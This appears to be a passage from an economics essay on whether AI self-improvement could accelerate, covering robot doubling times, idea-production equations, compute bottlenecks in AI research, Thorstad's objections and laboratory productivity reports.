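Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time for robots. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies, which have brains, take a week to grow from egg to adult in warm conditions and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in days. Rats take about six weeks. From these examples, they suggest a limit of days or weeks for robots.

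Organisms such as fruit flies are good evidence that no law of physics prevents complicated, self-controlled things from copying themselves in days. But a fly grows on food in which other organisms have already assembled sugars and proteins. It doesn't mine ore, and it can't build a machine tool. Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of this problem, noting that nobody can give a fruit fly arbitrary instructions as they can a computer. They suggest that fast replicators might switch at some point from multiplying to building more complex machines. If so, the doubling time should include the time spent building those machines.

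Animals also don't set a limit that machines can't beat, since evolution didn't select flies for how quickly they could rebuild an economy. The two-week minimum in the middle case is best read as an illustration. It happens to be close to the 16-day doubling time of Binder's solar design, which at least starts from industrial materials.

Biology also gives reason to be cautious about predicting acceleration. A colony of bacteria with plenty of food and room grows exponentially, but its billionth member divides no faster than its first. Faster division requires a genetic change, which is new information. Bacteria have been copying themselves for billions of years and still take minutes or hours to divide.

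### What to measure

The machine time and energy needed, across the whole supply chain, to make one more unit of productive capacity are a better guide than the price of robots, which also includes wages, profits and research. If the time and energy needed fell with each doubling of a robot maker's output, but new production lines took as long as ever to start working, copying that capacity would not get much faster.

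A company could separate the effects of experience from those of research by freezing a machine's design in some of its factories and improving it in others. Gains in the factories with the frozen design would come from production alone. Government orders could also help, because a large order for one type of equipment but not for a similar one raises output for reasons unrelated to cost. Economists could then compare the two types over the same years.

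Ordinary industries such as machine tools, steel and transformers would be the most informative. If they needed a fifth less equipment per unit of capacity with each doubling of output, over five or six doublings, Davidson and Hadshar's middle case would be credible. If only robots and chips improved that fast, growth would speed up briefly, until the slower-improving industries limited it.

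## Whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips

Copying a robot takes metal and machine time, but a better method for training AI models can be used on every existing chip as soon as someone finds it. AI research is therefore the clearest case for the knowledge view. If AI systems did the research, better software would have the same effect as adding researchers, and progress could in principle accelerate even if nobody made another chip. The main doubt is whether those AI researchers could make much progress without more computing power for their experiments.

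*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, measures software efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. For example, better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### When the researchers are software

Let A be software efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Jones's equation for ideas then becomes

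dA/dt = g · L^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated effort, while β (1 − φ in the earlier notation) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K, and one AI researcher needs c chips at the starting efficiency. The chips can then run AK/c researchers. Since K and c are constant, L rises in proportion to A, and

dA/dt = k · A^λ · A^(1−β) = k · A^(1+λ−β)

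This is the power law with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that software efficiency initially triples each year.

| β | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.4 months | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 8.1 months | 9.3 months | 10.7 months | 12.3 months |

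With β at 0.5, the singularity comes after 22 months. With β at 1.2, progress keeps slowing but doesn't stop. After ten years, software would be about 330 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling every year.

The ratio λ/β, the return to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. If both have been growing steadily, we can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which gives a return of one, the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. But the estimates they list for software range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training in small models, to tenfold for all training methods together. If research effort tripled each year, the return could be between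 about 0.4 and 2.1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but acknowledges that the data are limited.

### When experiments need chips

This derivation assumes that research takes only thought, but researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L with a mix of research labour and computing power for experiments, combined by the constant-elasticity formula. Because the stock of chips is fixed, the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

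| Elasticity σ | Condition for software to grow explosively |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β, where γ is the weight of computing power in research |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find |

The last condition is very demanding. If it held, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion, a result that Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

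The first table included a case that reached a singularity in 22 months. If σ is 0.5 in that case, and labour and computing power are equally important at the start, growth no longer accelerates. When software is four times as efficient as it was at the start, its growth rate has fallen to 80% of the initial value, and at sixteen times it is below half. Growth slows because the chips can run more and more researchers but only the same number of experiments.

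### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity with 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should buy a lot more of it when its relative price falls.

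Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means that when pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing, companies use about 28% more computing per employee. If this estimate is right, companies could easily substitute one input for the other, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of computing power. As the largest models grow, testing an idea at full size takes more computing, so Whitfill and Wu divide a company's research computing by the computing it uses to train its models. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

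The estimates disagree because computing got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Over the period, companies shifted spending from staff towards computing. If research depends on total computing power, they were shifting towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could easily replace staff. But if research depends on full-size experiments, they were spending more on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

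Neither estimate is strong evidence. If the first model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of one, the threshold in their theory. The difference from one is within the statistical error.

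The second estimate relies on the rough assumption that research computing was a third of training computing for every company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assume that the number of full-size experiments never changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also helped write, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. The definitions may differ, and an error of the same factor every year wouldn't change the elasticity. The elasticity would change if the true ratio drifted over the decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

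Other modellers tend to assume a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But studies of AI-driven growth often base such values on how easily machines replace workers in the wider economy, which is weak evidence about AI laboratories.

Researchers could get around the bottleneck if small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If they can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. A constant factor of a thousand doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but a factor that kept rising would. AI systems that got steadily better at designing small experiments would ease the chip shortage by adding knowledge.

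### What a fixed stock of chips would cost at first

AI models have been improving partly because companies train them on more chips. The calibration in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46% of the recent growth in METR's time horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power. It has the time horizon doubling about every four months. If computing power stopped growing and software progress continued at the same pace, the time horizon would double about every nine months. Software progress would have to become more than twice as fast to restore the present rate.

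The loss could be larger if software improvements depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that training methods have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. In an extreme version, better software helps only up to the level that the available computing can make use of. Capability is then

C = min(A, T) · T

where T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 10, capability rises until A reaches 10 and then stops at 100, however good the software becomes.

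Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past progress may understate what research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now.

### How strong the loop is now

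Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop without choosing an elasticity between labour and chips. AI progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training chips, if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures the capability of AI models on a common scale. In past data, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training computing doubles, so each point takes roughly 15% more computing or 15% better software. If the return to research is one, improving software by 15% requires about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself if each new point raises research effort by at least that much.

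Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold under this model, it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did. To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scores 16 points less. At that time, studies hadn't conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain.

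The comparison is very rough and depends heavily on the assumed return to research. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies only to people's work, while research also needs chips. If pay accounts for about a third of research costs, as in one estimate for training AI models, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 3% per point, which is too little at either rate of software improvement.

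An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four points would have raised productivity by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result supports the view that AI hasn't been driving its own acceleration for most of the past two years, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest models.

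Even if the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. AI might improve some parts of training very quickly and others hardly at all, and the slower parts would then come to use most of the compute. Some parts also have low ceilings. For example, if a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Growth would then speed up only temporarily. AI systems might also get much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at most other work.

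### Buying more chips

Companies with better AI models can earn more and buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this loop, using a framework that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek developed in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). The framework covers several stocks that help one another grow, such as software, chips and data. A matrix records, for each pair, how much faster one stock accumulates when the other is 1% larger. Growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above one.

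For example, suppose 1% more software raises yearly additions to software by 0.6% and to chips by 0.5%, while 1% more chips raises yearly additions to chips by 0.6% and to software by 0.5%. Neither stock could accelerate alone, because 0.6 is below one. But if both stocks grow by 1%, the additions to each rise by 1.1%, so both accelerate, and the largest eigenvalue is 1.1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Davidson et al.) finds that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation.

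*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the same reasoning to laboratories that learn from one another. Even if no single laboratory's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration alone, the industry's combined loop could be, because each laboratory's discoveries help the others. Measurements at one company could therefore understate the strength of the industry-wide loop.

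Capability could accelerate without AI doing any research, because better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. This would happen if each extra point on the capabilities index raised a company's budget by more than about 15%, and the company bought training chips in proportion. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. But investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, and some of the revenue growth would have happened without better models.

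One company can outbid others for chips without much effect on the price, but if every company tries to do so, they mostly push the price up until factories can make more. The supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the bottleneck has been easing quickly. Continuing at that rate would eventually require more electricity, more chip factories and a large share of the world's output, and the speed of construction would then limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the one through software.

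### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect a long period of accelerating growth in machine intelligence. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt it: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, chips face physical limits, and intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

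Thorstad uses computer chips as one example of ideas becoming harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while research productivity fell by a factor of 18. He expects such losses to add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

But the same figures suggest a high return to research. Productivity fell 18-fold while the rate of progress held steady, so research effort must have risen about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort yielded about five doublings in transistors. If chips had done that research, and the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, growth would have accelerated strongly. The equation for AI labour includes falling productivity, which prevents acceleration only if β exceeds λ. Thorstad is right,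 though, that past returns may not last, and chip research needed factories as well as researchers.

Thorstad's argument about intelligence is less persuasive. He points out that computing power has grown exponentially while ratings in chess and Go have risen linearly. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. However, those ratings are logarithms of playing strength, and the loop depends on how much research AI systems can do, whatever scale we use for intelligence. The capabilities index also rises linearly as computing power grows exponentially, and the loop would still sustain itself if each point let AI systems do enough additional research.

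Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers argues that more intelligent systems should be proportionally better at designing their successors. His example is Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person let him design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing can't show what happens after many rounds of design, when the easy discoveries are gone. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

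Thorstad's most serious objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole program can become at most ten times as fast. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate describes research with this kind of limit, and their first suggests there may be a way around it. Thorstad makes a strong case against confidence in a singularity, but even if a bottleneck limited research to ten times its current pace, that increase would still make an enormous difference.

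### What the laboratories report

Most evidence about AI's contribution to AI research comes from companies measuring themselves. According to Anthropic, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

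These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but not that AI software is improving faster. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the hundredfold rise at OpenAI is a rise in an input. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before but software progress isn't, the return to research has fallen.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the weak-link argument applied to computing. Better automated review might remove this constraint, but the next one could be experiments, which need chips.

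The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers shortages of energy or chips unlikely to stall progress because it sees no sign of the trend flattening. That is weak evidence about a fixed stock of chips, since the trend comes from years when the stock was growing quickly. Burtsev argues that more chips or researchers can speed up AI progress without strengthening the feedback, so rapid progress is not proof of self-amplification. Self-amplification can also be too slow at first for anyone to notice. He therefore recommends measuring how much each improvement helps the next round of research.

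Burtsev also finds that the length of a development cycle limits how fast gains can compound. If each gain leads to another 1.5 times as large in the next cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the gains double in size about every ten months at best, no matter how much research is done in parallel.

Researchers at METR, which is outside the AI laboratories, asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. People need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues see this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. This is only one task, and newer agents may get further, but the result bears more directly on the theory than a count of lines of code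 does.

### An experiment with labour and chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing. Using AI labour would make the experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

We wouldn't learn much from doubling labour, however. The table shows how much research output rises under the constant-elasticity formula if labour and computing start out equally important and only labour increases.

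| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 35 times |

With twice the labour, elasticities of 0.5 and 2.58 give results too close to tell apart in a noisy experiment. With a hundred times the labour, the results differ almost eighteenfold. No company can give a research team a hundred times as many people, but it could give the team a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping its computing for experiments the same. The agents should run on separate chips so that they don't use up that computing.

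Teams would also have to work at several model sizes, and the company would then test their best ideas in a full-size training run. If teams with many agents and small experiments found improvements that still worked at full size, AI research could accelerate for some time on existing chips. If their improvements mostly disappeared in large models, or if extra agents stopped helping once the experiments ran out, the pace of AI research would depend on how quickly factories could make more chips.
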